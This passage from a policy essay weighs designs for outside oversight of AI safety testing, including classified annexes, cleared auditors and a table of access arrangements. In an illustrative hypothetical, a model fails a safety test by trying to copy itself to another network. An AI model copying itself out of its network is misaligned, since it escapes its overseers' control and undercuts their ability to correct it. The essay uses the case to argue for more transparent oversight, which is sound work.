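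A public part can also mislead even if everything in it is true. Suppose M passed 19 of 20 safety tests and failed the other by trying to copy itself to another network. If the public part said only that "M passed 19 of 20 tests", it would be accurate, but a reader who couldn't see the annex would feel safer than she should.

A cleared reader from outside the agency, such as an auditor from GAO, could compare the public conclusions with the annex and publish a single statement on whether the annex would change a reasonable person's view of those conclusions. In M's case, the auditor would have to say yes. That answer would reveal very little to an enemy, but the agency could no longer present the result as good news. If the agency tried to classify the answer, the auditor could take it to the cleared members of Congress.

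Existing testing agreements would need new terms before they could keep outsiders involved. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The agreements also left out some frontier developers.

Congress could combine the strengths of the designs in the table, for example by creating a board with its own funding, a legal right to records, and members who choose their own successors. It could also give the board the right to describe what it has not seen, a right the OpenAI pilots already include.

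| Design | Depth of access | Who selects | Who pays | Can someone end the work? | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research centres (proposed) | Tests the model against the government's benchmark | The Pentagon | The Pentagon | Yes, the sponsor can withhold work or not renew | None; a classified report goes to the sponsor |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff, without architecture | Anthropic | METR and its donors | Yes, since the access is voluntary | Yes, with narrow redactions |
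| Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing | The pilots end after weeks or months, and OpenAI decides what follows | Yes, with redactions; Transluce can't publish on internal-only models |
| The accord's auditor | Largely up to the company | The company | Probably the company | Yes, by the company | Largely up to the company |
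| JASON | Briefings and documents from the sponsor | Its own members | The agency that wants the study | Yes, the sponsor can end the contract | The sponsor decides |
| Nuclear safety board | A legal right to sites, staff and records | The president and Senate | Congress | Congress can abolish it, and a president can leave seats empty | Yes, except for classified material |
| Pentagon testing office | A legal right to records, and approval of test plans | The president and Senate | Congress, through the Pentagon | The president can remove the director, and the secretary can cut staff | An unclassified annual report |
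| Public report with classified annex | The same as its authors have | Depends on the authors | Depends on the authors | Depends on the authors | The public part only |
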